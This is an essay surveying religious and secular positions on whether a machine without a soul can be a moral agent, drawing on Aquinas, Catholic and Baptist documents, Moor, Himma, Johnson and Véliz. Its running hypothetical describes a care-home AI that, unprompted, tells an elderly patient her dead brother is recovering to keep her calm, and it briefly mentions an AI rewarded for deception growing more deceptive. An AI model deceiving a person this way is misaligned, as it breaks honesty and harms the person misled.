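# Can a machine without a soul be a moral agent? Religious and philosophical positions

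## What the question asks: souls, agents and responsibility

Whether a machine can be a moral agent is a question in ethics, theology and the philosophy of mind. A moral agent is a being that can act rightly or wrongly and can fittingly be praised or blamed for it. Ordinary adult humans are the standard example. A falling rock can kill someone, but nobody blames the rock. "Machine" covers robots and software, especially artificial intelligence (AI). Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, uses "AI" broadly to mean any artificial computational system that shows complex behaviour that helps to reach goals.

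Many religious believers hold that only a being with a soul can do right or wrong in the full sense, so a machine never can. Many secular philosophers reach the same conclusion without appealing to souls. Others think any being with the right capacities can be a moral agent, whatever it is made of. Some put machines in a separate category, and some fear what a being with free choice but no soul would do.

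In an invented case, a care home uses a machine that talks with its patients, reminds them to take their medicine and calls a nurse when something seems wrong. One patient, an elderly woman, asks the machine every evening about her brother, who is in hospital. The brother dies. The machine has the news from the home's records, but when she asks, it tells her that he is recovering, because this will keep her calm. Nobody told it to lie, and neither the home nor the manufacturer foresaw that it would. She misses the funeral. Two weeks later a visitor accidentally reveals the truth, and she stops trusting anyone who looks after her, refuses her medicine and falls seriously ill. If a nurse had told the same lie, the family would know whom to blame.

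### Agents, moral agents and moral patients

Software engineers use the word "agent" broadly, for any program that pursues a task without a person steering each step and does some reasoning about the task. The care-home machine qualifies, and so does a chess program. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, call such things "ordinary" agents, meaning active entities that have no moral status.

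Philosophers usually require more. In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, Kenneth Himma defines an agent as an intentional being that performs acts. People and dogs perform acts, but a tree growing leaves does not. A moral agent must also be accountable for its behaviour under moral standards. Himma reports wide agreement on two conditions for this, each necessary and together sufficient.

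One condition is free choice. The being must at least be the direct cause of what it does. If someone injects a man with a drug that causes irresistible rage, the man has not freely chosen his violence. The other condition is knowledge of right and wrong, which Himma breaks down into several abilities. The being must understand concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", and grasp basic principles, for instance that one may not deliberately harm people who have done nothing to warrant it. It must also notice which facts make a principle relevant, such as that a loaded gun is pointed at someone's head, and apply the principle correctly in clear cases.

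The care-home machine could seem to do well on that list. It might, for example, give a sensible answer if asked in the abstract whether one should lie to the bereaved. But Himma thinks it reasonable to suppose that all these capacities require consciousness, because praise and punishment are rational responses only to beings that can feel emotions such as pride and shame. His claim is about the purpose of blame, so a machine's score on a test of moral reasoning does not refute it.

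A moral patient is a being that can be wronged, whether or not it can do wrong. A newborn baby is a moral patient but not a moral agent, while the woman in the care home is both. Whether anyone could wrong the machine, for example by deleting it, is a separate question from whether the machine wronged her, though the word "person" often covers both. According to an essay in Aeon on artificial souls, treating a machine as a person would mean granting it both moral worth and moral responsibility.

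Some writers define moral agency without reference to blame, which often leads to misunderstanding. *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2011) counts as a moral agent anything that can in principle be a source of moral action. *Artificial agents and their moral nature* defends a "mind-less morality" in which artificial moral agents need not have free will, mental states or responsibility. By that definition, the care-home machine is already a moral agent, since the harm came from its act. Someone who says this does not contradict a believer who denies that the machine can be guilty, because they use "moral agent" to mean different things.

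### Moor's four grades of ethical machine

The most widely used classification in this field comes from the philosopher James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*. The lowest grade is the ethical impact agent, whose actions have good or bad consequences whether or not anyone intended them. Examples include a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time and the robotic camel jockeys of Qatar, which reduce the exploitation of children as riders. The next grade is the implicit ethical agent, which has safety or honesty built into its design, such as a cash machine that pays out the right amount or a cockpit device that warns of a collision. Moor says that vice can be built in too, as when a virus makes a computer send spam.

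An explicit ethical agent can identify ethically relevant information in many kinds of situation, decide what to do, and resolve conflicts between principles reasonably. Moor describes it as acting from ethics, not merely according to ethics. His fictional examples are the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories, which consult three built-in laws before they act. The full ethical agent, the highest category, also has consciousness, free will and intentionality, the property of having thoughts that are about something.

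The care-home machine is at least an ethical impact agent. Whether it is an explicit one depends on how it came to lie. It is explicit if it weighed the patient's distress against her claim to the truth, but if training had simply left it with a habit of producing soothing sentences, it looks more like the cash machine with a fault. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, grants that implicit and explicit agents may in some cases differ only in degree, and requires only that an explicit agent have general principles or act as if it had them. He considered even explicit ethical robots futuristic at the time. Chatbots now give moral verdicts with reasons on request, so explicit agents no longer look remote, at least if acting as if one had principles is enough.

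Moor doubts that a machine needs consciousness or free will to do ethics. A chess program has neither, yet it plays excellent chess because it receives the right information and processes it well. Humans need freedom to overcome temptation, but engineers might build robots without temptations, more like angels than like people. This is a good argument about competence but a much weaker one about accountability, since a program can win a chess tournament without deserving any credit for it. Moor seems to accept this. He proposes that people hold a robot short of full agency causally responsible and then repair it, as they would a faulty lift. Therefore only his fourth grade, full agency, is moral agency in the sense that makes blame fitting.

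Moor noted in an earlier paper that many people see a "bright line" in front of that fourth grade. Some argue that nothing below the line is an ethical agent in any sense, and others argue that no machine could ever cross it. The argument from the soul supports the second position.

### Responsibility and two kinds of free will

To be morally responsible for an act is to be someone others may fittingly praise, blame or punish for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) gives the definition that most of the free-will debate assumes: a person is accountable for an act if she deserves blame when it is wrong, or praise when it goes beyond what others could reasonably expect of her. To be deserved, the blame must be fitting because of what she did, not merely useful as a deterrent. Blaming her in this way would be unfair unless the act was up to her, and philosophers disagree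 about what that requires.

Libertarian free will (unrelated to the political doctrine) is the power to choose in a way that prior causes do not settle. A person with this power could have chosen otherwise even if everything up to the moment of choice, including her character, her desires and the laws of nature, had been the same. In the best-known argument for requiring this much, Peter van Inwagen reasons that if every act follows from the distant past and the laws of nature, and neither is up to us, then our acts are not up to us either. Thomas Reid had already argued about blame in 1788 that if another being causes a person's decision, directly or through instruments it directs, the deed belongs to that other being. If training and input settle everything the care-home machine does, it has no libertarian freedom. Adding a random-number generator would not help, because a lie produced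 by chance would be no more the machine's own than one settled by training and input.

Compatibilist free will is the power to choose for one's own reasons, and it can exist even if prior causes determine the choice. The idea goes back at least to the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, who held that an act is up to you when it comes about through your own choice and your own view of the options. In the modern account of John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, the process that produces the act must be responsive to reasons. It must be able to recognise moral reasons, and in some possible situation it must react to a sufficient reason by producing a different act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man whose agoraphobia is so severe that no reason would get him to leave the house. He does not stay in freely, even though nobody is keeping him there.

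Engineers could answer that question about the care-home machine by experiment. They could rerun the case with the woman saying beforehand that she wants to hear bad news at once. If the machine then tells her the truth, it has some of what compatibilists require.

Critics of compatibilism reply with cases of manipulation, one of which resembles a machine's situation. Alfred Mele imagines a goddess who uses her foresight to assemble a human embryo so that, thirty years later, the grown man will commit the murder she wants, for reasons he fully endorses. Many people judge that he is not responsible, though he passes the compatibilist tests. Fischer and Ravizza answer that the agent must also have come to take responsibility for the process that leads him to act. The makers of the care-home machine had far less foresight than the goddess and did not want the machine to lie. But they gave it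 its priorities, and it is unclear what it would mean for the machine to take responsibility for them.

### Three accounts of the soul

"Soul" has meant very different things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Soul*, the soul in Homer is what a warrior risks in battle and loses in death. Later Greeks used "ensouled" as the ordinary word for "alive", and Thales reportedly said magnets had souls because they can move iron. By the end of the fifth century BC, Greeks also attributed courage, justice and planning to the soul. They had connected the soul with guilt before Plato's philosophy and Christianity, as in a courtroom speech by Antiphon in which the speaker urges the jury to take from the accused "the soul that planned the crime".

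On the first account the soul is a separate thinking substance. In Plato's *Phaedo* it reasons, governs the body and survives the body's death. Descartes held that animal bodies are elaborate clockwork, while humans must also have a separable mind. Broadie (2001) points out that Plato, unlike Descartes, identifies the intellect with whatever makes the body alive.

For Aristotle, the soul is the form of a living body. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Psychology* quotes his definition of it as the "first actuality of a natural organic body". This means that a soul is the organised set of abilities that lets a living thing do what its kind does. Plants feed and grow, animals also perceive, and humans also reason. The soul is not a separate thing inside the body, just as the ability to see is not a separate thing inside the eye. Thomas Aquinas adopted this account for Christianity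 and held that the human, or rational, soul has two powers, intellect and will, that do not operate through any bodily organ.

Buddhist traditions mostly deny that people have a lasting self that could be a soul. A person is a changing stream of bodily and mental events, which the texts sort into five groups: body, feeling, perception, mental formations (including intentions) and consciousness. An old analogy compares a person to a chariot, which is only its parts arranged in a certain way. These traditions still hold that acts can be right or wrong. An act has moral weight because of the intention behind it, and the act's results fall on later stages of the same stream.

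These accounts of the soul have very different implications for machines. If the soul is a separate substance, examining a machine's circuits could neither find it nor rule it out. If it is the form of a living body, the care-home machine has no soul of any kind, because it does not feed, grow or reproduce. And if humans have no lasting self either, the lack of one cannot be what separates the machine from the nurse.

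### The argument from the soul

The case against machine moral agency has a simple form:

1. Moral agency needs understanding, free choice and conscience.
2. These need a soul.
3. No machine has a soul.
4. So no machine is a moral agent.

Conscience here means the capacity to judge one's own acts by a standard of right and wrong and to feel the force of that judgement, as in guilt. The conclusion follows from the premises only if "soul" has the same meaning in steps 2 and 3, and it is hard to support both steps with a single meaning. Aristotle's account makes it nearly certain that present machines lack a soul, because they are not alive, but it does not by itself show why understanding or free choice should require life. Descartes gives a direct reason to think that thought needs a soul, but leaves it unclear how anyone could know that a given machine lacks one. Using Descartes's account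 for step 2 and Aristotle's for step 3 does not prove the conclusion, because the two accounts mean different things by "soul".

The main positions differ over which steps of the argument to accept. On the tool view, a machine is only an instrument, and people alone answer for what it does. Religious believers who hold this view accept all four steps. Its secular defenders accept step 1 and the conclusion, but they replace the soul with something else that machines lack, such as consciousness or the capacity to suffer under punishment. On the neutral-category view, the conclusion is true because a machine cannot be guilty, but it does not follow that the machine is a mere tool. Those who think a soulless chooser would be dangerous accept only half of step 2, since they grant that a machine could choose freely without a soul but deny that it could have a conscience without one. On the functional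 view, anything that can choose and respond to reasons in the right way is a moral agent, so its defenders keep some version of step 1 and reject step 2. Some religious thinkers deny that step 3 must always be true, because they see nothing to stop God from giving a machine a soul. Others, including Buddhists, reject step 2 because they never thought that moral agency depended on a soul.

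## The religious case that a machine can only be a tool

Religious believers who hold the tool view accept every step of the argument from the soul. Catholics have developed this case in the most detail, because their Church has definite teaching on what a soul is, where it comes from and what powers it has. They mostly follow Thomas Aquinas's thirteenth-century account of the rational soul.

### The argument from the Catechism

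Michael Augros, who teaches at Thomas Aquinas College in New England, gives a short version in the National Catholic Register's *AI Has No Soul*, a commentary for Catholic readers. He takes his premises from the Catechism, the official summary of Catholic teaching:

1. Intellect and will are spiritual powers, and they belong to a spiritual soul.
2. God creates every spiritual soul directly.
3. So no engineer or company can make one.
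4. So an AI system has no spiritual soul, and therefore no intellect or will.
5. A being is free only because it has intellect and will, so an AI system is not free either.

In this tradition, the intellect is the power to grasp what a thing is and to judge what is true. The will is the power to want something because one judges it good. Both are "spiritual" because neither works through a bodily organ. The eye sees a judge passing sentence, but on this view no part of the body grasps what justice is. The argument doesn't depend on how a machine works, so its conclusion applies to every machine, present or future.

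Augros grants that machines may produce results that people can produce only by thinking. He compares them to a thermostat, which "senses" a cold room and "decides" to heat it. The room does get warmer, though the thermostat is aware of nothing. He therefore doesn't take an impressive answer from a chatbot as a sign of a mind behind it.

Step 4 does not quite follow from step 3. Catholics believe that parents conceive their child's body but God creates the soul. If so, the engineers' inability to make souls does not show that their machine lacks one. Some religious thinkers allow, for this reason, that God could give a soul to a machine. Augros needs a further reason to rule this out. His comparison with a bronze statue can supply one, though he makes that comparison for another purpose.

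### The bronze statue

Animals see, remember and feel fear without a spiritual soul, so perhaps a machine could have at least these lower powers. In response, Augros starts from the Catechism's teaching that the human soul is the form of the body. Augros reasons that an animal's soul must likewise be what makes matter into one living thing of a certain kind, able to do what that kind does.

The shape of a bronze statue, by contrast, does not make the bronze what it is. The bronze was bronze before the sculptor cast it and would still be bronze if someone melted the statue down. Augros argues that the architecture of an AI system likewise arranges components that already are what they are, and does not turn them into a single living being. He says the same of computers that engineers might build from living cells. Each cell would be alive, but not because of the engineers' arrangement, and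 the cells together would not form one organism. He concludes that a machine has no soul, not even an animal one, and no sensation or emotion.

If that is right, it closes most of the gap in the argument from the Catechism. A soul makes its body into one living thing, so a computer to which God gave a soul would become a new kind of creature with computer parts for a body. Anything that remained only an artefact would have no soul, whatever God is able to do.

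The comparison faces an obvious objection from chemistry. A dog's parts also seem to keep their own nature, since a carbon atom in a dog's muscle is still a carbon atom. Followers of Aquinas reply that inside a living thing the elements keep their powers but no longer exist as separate things. They add that the dog as a whole does things that none of its ingredients does, such as healing its own wounds. Someone who thinks a dog is an intricate arrangement of molecules will still see only a difference of degree between the dog and the computer. Augros admits that Catholic doctrine is less explicit about these lower powers than about intellect and will.

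### Why Aquinas's angels matter

Aquinas explains in the *Summa Theologiae* why intellect and will matter for blame. A sheep that sees a wolf judges by instinct that it should run and cannot weigh the matter. A human can compare courses of action and judge for or against each. If humans could not do this, Aquinas argues, it would be pointless to advise, command, reward or punish them. He holds that freedom comes from the intellect's ability to see more than one option as good in some respect, which lets the will choose between them.

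None of this refers to a body, and Aquinas applies it to angels, which he considers intellects without bodies. Angels are not souls, because a soul is by definition the form of a body, and angels are not the form of any body. Yet they have intellect, will and free choice, and God justly punishes those that sinned through pride. For Aquinas, therefore, a being can be guilty without having a soul or being one.

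Strictly, then, Aquinas holds that a moral agent needs an immaterial intellect and will. In humans these are powers of the rational soul, so "a moral agent needs a soul" is a fair summary for beings with bodies. The argument from the soul risks using "soul" in two senses, but a follower of Aquinas can avoid the word by arguing that moral agency needs an immaterial intellect and will, that no machine has them, and that therefore no machine is a moral agent.

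But this revision weakens the statue comparison. Aquinas holds angels responsible, even though an angel does not make any matter into a living body either. So showing that a machine is not a living organism does not prove that it cannot be guilty. The case depends on the claim that understanding is immaterial and that no arrangement of matter could produce it. Aquinas and later philosophers have argued for this claim without relying on the Catechism.

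Aquinas also held that an angel appearing in human form moves the body without becoming its soul, and that the body is not alive. By the same reasoning, if a spirit spoke through a computer, the spirit would be the moral agent and the computer would be its instrument.

### Antiqua et Nova

The Vatican's offices for doctrine and for culture issued the Church's first long treatment of the subject, the note *Antiqua et Nova*, in January 2025. *Antiqua et Nova* objects to using "intelligence" in the same sense for humans and machines. Engineers assess a machine by its outputs, as in Alan Turing's test, which a machine passes if people cannot tell its behaviour from a human's. In the Catholic account, human intelligence belongs to the whole person, with a body, a history and relationships. *Antiqua et Nova* adopts Aquinas's distinction between *intellectus*, the direct grasp of a truth, and *ratio*,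 the step-by-step reasoning that leads to a judgement. In these terms, AI imitates some of the results of *ratio* but has no *intellectus*.

Andrea Tornielli took the same position in the Vatican newspaper a few days later. In *AI* (2025), he calls the name "artificial intelligence" misleading because the machine performs tasks without thinking and does not understand what its symbols mean.

*Antiqua et Nova*, a Vatican note, says that a human, unlike a machine, is "truly a moral agent", one who decides freely and accepts the consequences. It says that only the human has a conscience, which urges the person to do good and avoid evil. Because full moral causality belongs only to persons, the note concludes that people must be able to identify who is responsible for an AI system at each stage, and that those who hand a task to a machine remain responsible for the power they have delegated.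 It quotes Pope Francis, who contrasted the machine's technical choice among possibilities with the human capacity to decide in the heart.

The note describes AI as unable "currently" to replicate moral discernment, which complicates its use as support for Augros, who holds that no system will ever think or choose. The limits of present systems can only support a claim about present systems, so the stronger claim has to come from the note's teaching that the intellect's reach beyond the material world and the freedom of the will belong to the soul.

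### Magnifica Humanitas

Pope Leo XIV took up the subject in a more authoritative document, the encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching) *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026). He signed it on 15 May, for the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's encyclical on industrial labour, and presented it ten days later. He opens his discussion of AI, in paragraph 98, by cautioning that anything said about AI may soon be out of date and that everyone, including the developers, understands only a little of how these systems work. He describes them as more "cultivated" than "built" because developers set up a framework in which the system grows, without designing each detail. He adds that its internal representations and processes are for now unknown.

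In paragraph 99, Leo denies that AI systems have experiences or a body, feel joy or pain, or know from within what love, work or responsibility mean. He also denies that they have a moral conscience, because they do not judge good and evil, grasp the ultimate meaning of a situation or bear responsibility for consequences. The last of these reasons comes close to assuming what the tool view is supposed to prove. The argument therefore depends on the other two, which conflict with appearances, since chatbots give moral verdicts when asked. Leo answers that such systems imitate moral language without understanding it.

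In paragraph 99, Leo appeals to experience, the body and relationships, without mentioning the soul. Many people without religious beliefs would also accept these considerations as relevant. He also says that people learn by growing through choices, mistakes, forgiveness and fidelity, whereas a machine adapts statistically to data and feedback, which can work very well without any inner growth.

### Why a machine can lack a conscience without being neutral

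Five paragraphs later, Leo writes that we cannot consider AI morally neutral. A reader could take this as a contradiction, because if a machine cannot be good or evil, it might seem that the machine is neutral and only its use is right or wrong.

Suppose a shopkeeper sets his scale to read 100 grams too heavy. Every customer pays too much, even when an honest assistant who doesn't know this weighs the goods. The scale is not neutral, because it is set to favor the shopkeeper, and using it with good intentions doesn't change that. But we would accuse the shopkeeper of theft, not the scale, because the dishonesty is his.

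Leo argues in paragraph 104 that every technical tool embodies choices and priorities through what it measures, ignores and optimises, and through how it classifies people. For him, it is not enough to "use well" a system that treats some lives as less worthy or shuts people out with no possibility of appeal, because its criteria are already unjust. This claim is about a machine's design and effects, so it is consistent with the view that a machine has no conscience and cannot answer for them. Moor's implicit ethical agents, such as the honest cash machine and the virus that sends spam, also have good or bad built in, but people could not blame them for it.

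The two claims also support each other. Because design carries values and the machine cannot answer for them, its designers must. If AI were neutral, they could say they only built it and blame the user for any wrong. Leo therefore asks in paragraph 105 that responsibility be clear at every stage, from those who design and develop a system to those who rely on it for decisions. Someone must be able to account for a decision, justify it, monitor it and repair the harm it causes.

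The shopkeeper knew what he was doing, but Leo's own description of AI as "cultivated" implies that its developers may not. Training can leave a system with priorities that nobody chose. Someone who holds the tool view can still blame the people who grew such a system and released it without knowing its priorities, but for carelessness rather than the deliberate cheating of a shopkeeper who sets a false scale.

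Paragraph 107 concerns alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values. Leo does not oppose it, but he considers it insufficient unless people can publicly debate which ethical framework a system follows and test that framework against a shared idea of justice. Without such a debate, he warns, the few who control these systems would decide their morality for everyone else. This worry makes sense if a machine is only a tool, because even a "more moral" machine would then have no morality of its own. Its values would have to come from particular people, and everyone else would have a reason to ask who those people are.

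### Wojtyła on becoming good or bad by acting

Karol Wojtyła, later Pope John Paul II, gave a fuller philosophical account of the inner growth that Leo mentions. His *Person and Act* (1969) starts from the difference we experience between what we do, such as telling a lie, and what merely happens in us, such as a heartbeat. When we act, we also shape ourselves. Someone who lies becomes to that extent a liar, even if nobody finds out. Wojtyła calls this self-determination. It requires self-possession, meaning that we are our own to commit, and self-governance. The Gibbons Institute's *The Future of Personhood and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* reports a talk by a Father Brent, who lists these properties among Wojtyła's marks of a person and offers them as an alternative to measuring human beings by efficiency.

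The technology ethicist Richard Spinello uses Wojtyła's account to argue against the idea of artificial moral agents. On this account, a machine can cause harm, but nothing it does is its own act, because it has no self that the act could make better or worse. A definition of moral agency that leaves out mental states, such as the "mind-less morality" that some philosophers of information defend, would leave out what makes an act someone's own.

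A defender of machine agency could point out that some systems change as a result of what they do. A program that learns by trial and error becomes more likely to repeat whatever was rewarded, so one rewarded for deceiving people may become more deceptive. Wojtyła's followers can reply that this change happens to the program, under a rule its developers chose. Children do not choose their upbringing either, but they can later examine how it shaped them and endorse or resist the result.

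Wojtyła's argument has an advantage over the Catechism's because a reader can check its starting point without accepting any doctrine. But it is less useful for deciding a doubtful case, because people know from their own experience that they act but cannot look inside a machine to see whether anything there does the same.

### Protestant versions

Protestants who hold the tool view usually start from the biblical teaching that God made humans in his image. The Southern Baptist Convention's *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies* describes AI as a product of gifts that God gave to humanity. It states that designers give AI values and purposes, and that AI shapes its users, including their understanding of God. But it holds that "we alone, as distinct moral agents created by God" bear the moral responsibility for developing and using AI. According to the Baptist Standard's *SBC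 adopts resolution on AI and emerging technologies* (2023), observers believed the resolution was the first statement on AI ethics from a major denominational body.

The resolution criticises the assumption that being human depends on capabilities. Its supporters hold that it depends on a status that God grants, so no improvement in a machine's abilities could count in its favour. Aquinas instead holds that a machine lacks intellect and will, and it would at least make sense to ask whether some machine had them. The argument from status leaves more to explain, because a status can give a being worth, as it does for a newborn baby, without making it a moral agent. Explaining how a being can be guilty still requires something like intellect and will.

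In June 2026, a month after Leo's encyclical, a group of Southern Baptist leaders published Lifeway's *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry* (2026). The statement agrees with Leo, advising ministers that technology is not morally neutral but that people, not machines, are responsible for how they develop and use it. Islam, too, teaches that the soul comes from God, though Muslims differ on what this means for machines.

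### Does the case assume the doctrine it needs?

An unbeliever may object that the Catholic case assumes its conclusion. Its premises are that understanding is a power of a spiritual soul and that only God makes such souls. Accepting both already rules out a machine that understands, and someone who doubts that conclusion will doubt the premises for the same reason.

Augros has a fair answer for his own readers. He is telling Catholics what follows from their existing beliefs, and the Church did not adopt its teaching on the soul to settle a debate about computers. People often learn something new by working out what their beliefs imply. But this answer gives unbelievers no reason to agree. To persuade them, a Catholic needs the philosophical arguments that thought is immaterial, and outside the Church the case is only as strong as those arguments.

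A critic writing for AI and Faith makes a related complaint: *Antiqua et Nova* describes AI by how it functions but human intelligence by the ideal of the whole person, so AI is bound to compare poorly. The critic observes that real people often have a poor relationship with the truth, and that many do not care for the world as stewards. The critic also questions who is entitled to call a relationship with an AI system inauthentic merely because it is different, if the person entered into it knowingly.

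The Vatican replies that it deliberately judges humans and machines differently. Reason belongs to human nature whether a person uses it well or badly, and human dignity does not depend on skill, so an unborn child or an unconscious patient has it in full. On this view, even a liar has a relationship with the truth, though a bad one, which a machine lacks. Neither a person's failures nor a machine's successes therefore show what kind of being each is.

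That is consistent, but if no behaviour could count as evidence of understanding in a machine, a sceptic cannot test the claim that machines lack it. The Catholic can still explain how we know that other people understand, because they are human and understanding belongs to human nature. We have no comparable way to know whether a new kind of thing understands. Most people have only its behaviour as evidence, and under this argument they must disregard it.

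### How much does paragraph 98 concede?

The other objection draws on the encyclical itself. Leo writes in paragraph 98 that the inner workings of AI systems are largely unknown, so it is hard to see how he can be sure in paragraph 99 that these systems understand nothing and feel nothing. Leo XIV (2026) is similarly modest in *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV*, where he acknowledges that the Church has no technical answers and offers instead what he calls a wisdom about the human.

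A defender can reply that we can often rule out a claim about a thing without knowing how the thing works. Someone who doesn't know how a camera forms an image can still be certain that it does not enjoy what it photographs. On this reply, scientists studying AI lack only the details of which computations produce which outputs. The Catholic claim is that no computation is an act of intellect, so learning those details would not change the conclusion.

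This protects the claims about intellect, will and conscience, if one accepts that these are immaterial. It does much less for the claim that machines feel neither joy nor pain, because in Aquinas's own account sensation and emotion are bodily powers, which animals have without a spiritual soul. Ignorance of how a physical system works seems to matter much more when the question is whether it has these powers. A defender of the claim must therefore rely on the statue comparison, the more disputable of Augros's two arguments. Augros also writes that language models plainly understand nothing, given how they operate. He published this before the encyclical appeared, and it is hard to reconcile with Leo's view that nobody yet knows much about how they operate.

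Even if a machine did turn out to feel pain, it would not be a moral agent on Aquinas's account. It would resemble the sheep that runs from the wolf. People could wrong it by hurting it, so it would be a moral patient, but without intellect and will it could not be guilty of anything.

Leo's word "cultivated" does not refute the statue comparison either, although its association with living plants may suggest that a trained system is more like an organism than a statue. Training changes a set of numbers that a computer stores, and the chips remain chips, just as the statue's bronze remains bronze.

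### The verdict on the care home

On the religious view that machines are only tools, a care-home machine that falsely tells a woman her brother is recovering does nothing wrong and, strictly speaking, does not lie. Aquinas defines a lie as a statement contrary to what the speaker has in mind. A machine with no intellect has nothing in mind to contradict, so it only produces a false sentence. A nurse who said the same thing to spare the woman pain would be lying. Aquinas counts even kindly lies as sins, though usually lesser ones.

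The wrong therefore lies with people. The manufacturer set the machine's priorities, and if those put a patient's calm above the truth, the machine was not neutral on the evening the woman first asked her question. By the standard of paragraph 107, the patients and their families should have had some say in those priorities. The home let a machine speak to patients about their relatives, and by the Vatican's reasoning the home remained responsible for the task it delegated. Leo would probably trace the fault further back, because the woman asked a machine about her brother every evening and it seems no person was there to ask. He counts keeping an elderly person company among the simple acts by which people learn to care for one another. He accepts that technology can support such care, but warns that imitation care is riskiest where real relationships are missing.

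So the home and the manufacturer owe her an explanation, an apology and whatever repair is still possible. It is harder to say how much blame either deserves, because neither foresaw the lie. We can use the tool view to identify the people who must answer for it, but some of them may have been careless at worst.

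## The secular case that a machine can only be a tool

Someone who does not believe in spiritual souls can still hold that only people are responsible for what a machine does. Several secular philosophers argue that machines lack something else a moral agent must have. Deborah Johnson says a moral agent must form its intentions freely, Kenneth Himma says it must be conscious, and Carissa Véliz says it must be able to feel pleasure and pain. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä say its values must be its own. Joanna Bryson instead argues that people should not make machines responsible, whether or not they could.

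### Borrowed intentions

Johnson (2006) argues in *Computer systems* that computers are "moral entities but not moral agents". She starts from five conditions that philosophers commonly set for an act to be open to moral judgement. The agent must have mental states, including beliefs, desires and an "intending to act". The agent's body must do something. The mental states must cause this behaviour and direct it at some state of the world. The behaviour must have an effect, and that effect must be on someone who can be helped or harmed by it.

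A computer can meet the last four conditions fairly easily. The care-home machine's internal states caused it to produce a sentence aimed at keeping the woman calm, and the sentence harmed her. But according to Johnson, the machine fails the first condition because it has no mental states and, above all, no intending to act. She illustrates this with two men, John and Jack, who have the same beliefs and desires. Both think a woman called Mary is about to do something terrible, want to stop her, and see a gun. Only John forms an intending to act, and he shoots. Johnson attributes the difference to the men's freedom, which she admits is somewhat mysterious, but she thinks accountability makes no sense without it.

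This is libertarian free will. A compatibilist would say that the two men must have differed in some other way, perhaps in how much each feared prison. *Can AI systems have free will? (2026)* gives a less mysterious account, in which a being has free will if it has the capacities that let us explain its behaviour as choice. On this account, many animals have free will, and AI systems might. Moral responsibility also requires moral cognition, which animals largely lack.

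Johnson also considers programs whose behaviour is not fully determined by prior causes. She replies that we cannot know whether this resembles human freedom in the way that matters morally. This gives a reason to doubt that computers can be moral agents on their own, but she draws the much stronger conclusion that they never can be.

The other half of her argument rests on design rather than freedom. A computer differs from a rock because people designed it to respond to certain inputs in certain ways. Johnson calls this built-in direction the machine's "intentionality", using the word in a weaker sense than having thoughts. When someone uses a computer, the intentions of both its designer and its user shape what it does. She imagines a child who steps on a landmine years after a battle. Neither the designers nor the soldiers meant to kill that child, and nobody was there to set off the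 mine. But it was in that field, ready to explode under enough weight, because of what they had intended. So the mine is not morally neutral, though it is not guilty either. Pope Leo makes both claims about AI, and Johnson reaches them without any religious premise.

One difficulty with the landmine comparison is that a landmine does exactly what its makers designed it to do, while developers no longer specify most of what a trained system does. Müller points out that the programmer of such a system does not really know which patterns in the data the system uses. Johnson anticipated part of this problem with the example of a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, plants a worm in each, and learns better methods as it goes, until neither its designer nor its user knows exactly how it works. She replies that the program still learns in the way its designer programmed it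 to learn, and that people who release something they don't understand are taking a risk.

Johnson's reply is right about the people but less convincing about the machine. The worm's designer wanted the break-ins, and learning only changed how the program carried them out. Nobody wanted the care-home machine to lie to a patient about a death. If its makers took a careless risk, we can blame them for that, but it does not follow that the lie expressed their intentions. Parents cannot foresee their children's acts either, and we do not treat a grown daughter's lies as her parents' acts. Johnson needs to explain how the machine differs from the daughter. She can say that the daughter chooses freely, but then she is again relying on a freedom that she herself finds mysterious. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents (2008)* raises the same problem by asking whether a program that rewrites itself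 could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it.

### Blame and consciousness

In his 2009 paper, Himma holds that free choice and moral knowledge require consciousness, because blame makes sense only for a being that can feel emotions such as shame. One could object that people blame an oil company for a spill, and courts fine it, though the company feels nothing beyond what its employees feel. Himma could reply that this blame makes sense because it reaches managers who can feel ashamed. But people also blame to tell a victim that she was wronged, or to make clear what they will not accept, and neither purpose requires the wrongdoer to feel anything. Himma's argument fails if these purposes are enough to make blame fitting, but it is much stronger if the wrongdoer must also deserve the blame, as most of the free-will debate assumes, because it is hard to see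 what an unconscious thing could deserve.

Other critics doubt that the usual conditions contain any such hidden requirement. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller (2021), in *First-person representations and responsible agency in AI*, argue that the standard versions of the control and knowledge conditions do not in principle stop an AI system from being a responsible agent. *Meta-ethics and AI (2026)* makes the more limited point that, in the way people actually talk, they can attribute a moral view to something as its own, in a social sense, without first establishing that it is conscious. The paper leaves open whether full moral responsibility needs consciousness. Himma could accept the point about how people talk, because people may attribute things to a machine that it does not have.

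Even if Himma is right about blame, the tool view also requires that machines are not conscious. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment (2025)* reports a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which about 22 per cent of philosophers of mind rejected or leaned towards rejecting consciousness in future AI systems, while about 50 per cent accepted or leaned towards accepting it. Those who accepted it may still think that today's machines are not conscious. But the claim that no machine will ever be a moral agent needs a further premise, for instance that only living organisms can be conscious.

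It may also be very hard to find out whether a machine is conscious. According to *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness (2026)*, different theories imply different signs of consciousness, and it is unclear whether the signs that work for animals and people indicate consciousness in an AI system. If so, a family that accepted Himma's argument might never learn whether the machine was something they could blame.

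### Can something that feels nothing understand harm?

Véliz (2021) argues in *Moral zombies* that moral agency requires feeling. Her example is the philosophical zombie, an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being and behaves like one but has no experiences. It would donate to charity and betray its friends as people do, but it would feel no joy at saving a life and no guilt at taking one. Its actions would do good and harm, but that is not enough to make it a moral agent, since hurricanes also do both. Véliz argues that algorithms resemble zombies in the tasks they take over from people.

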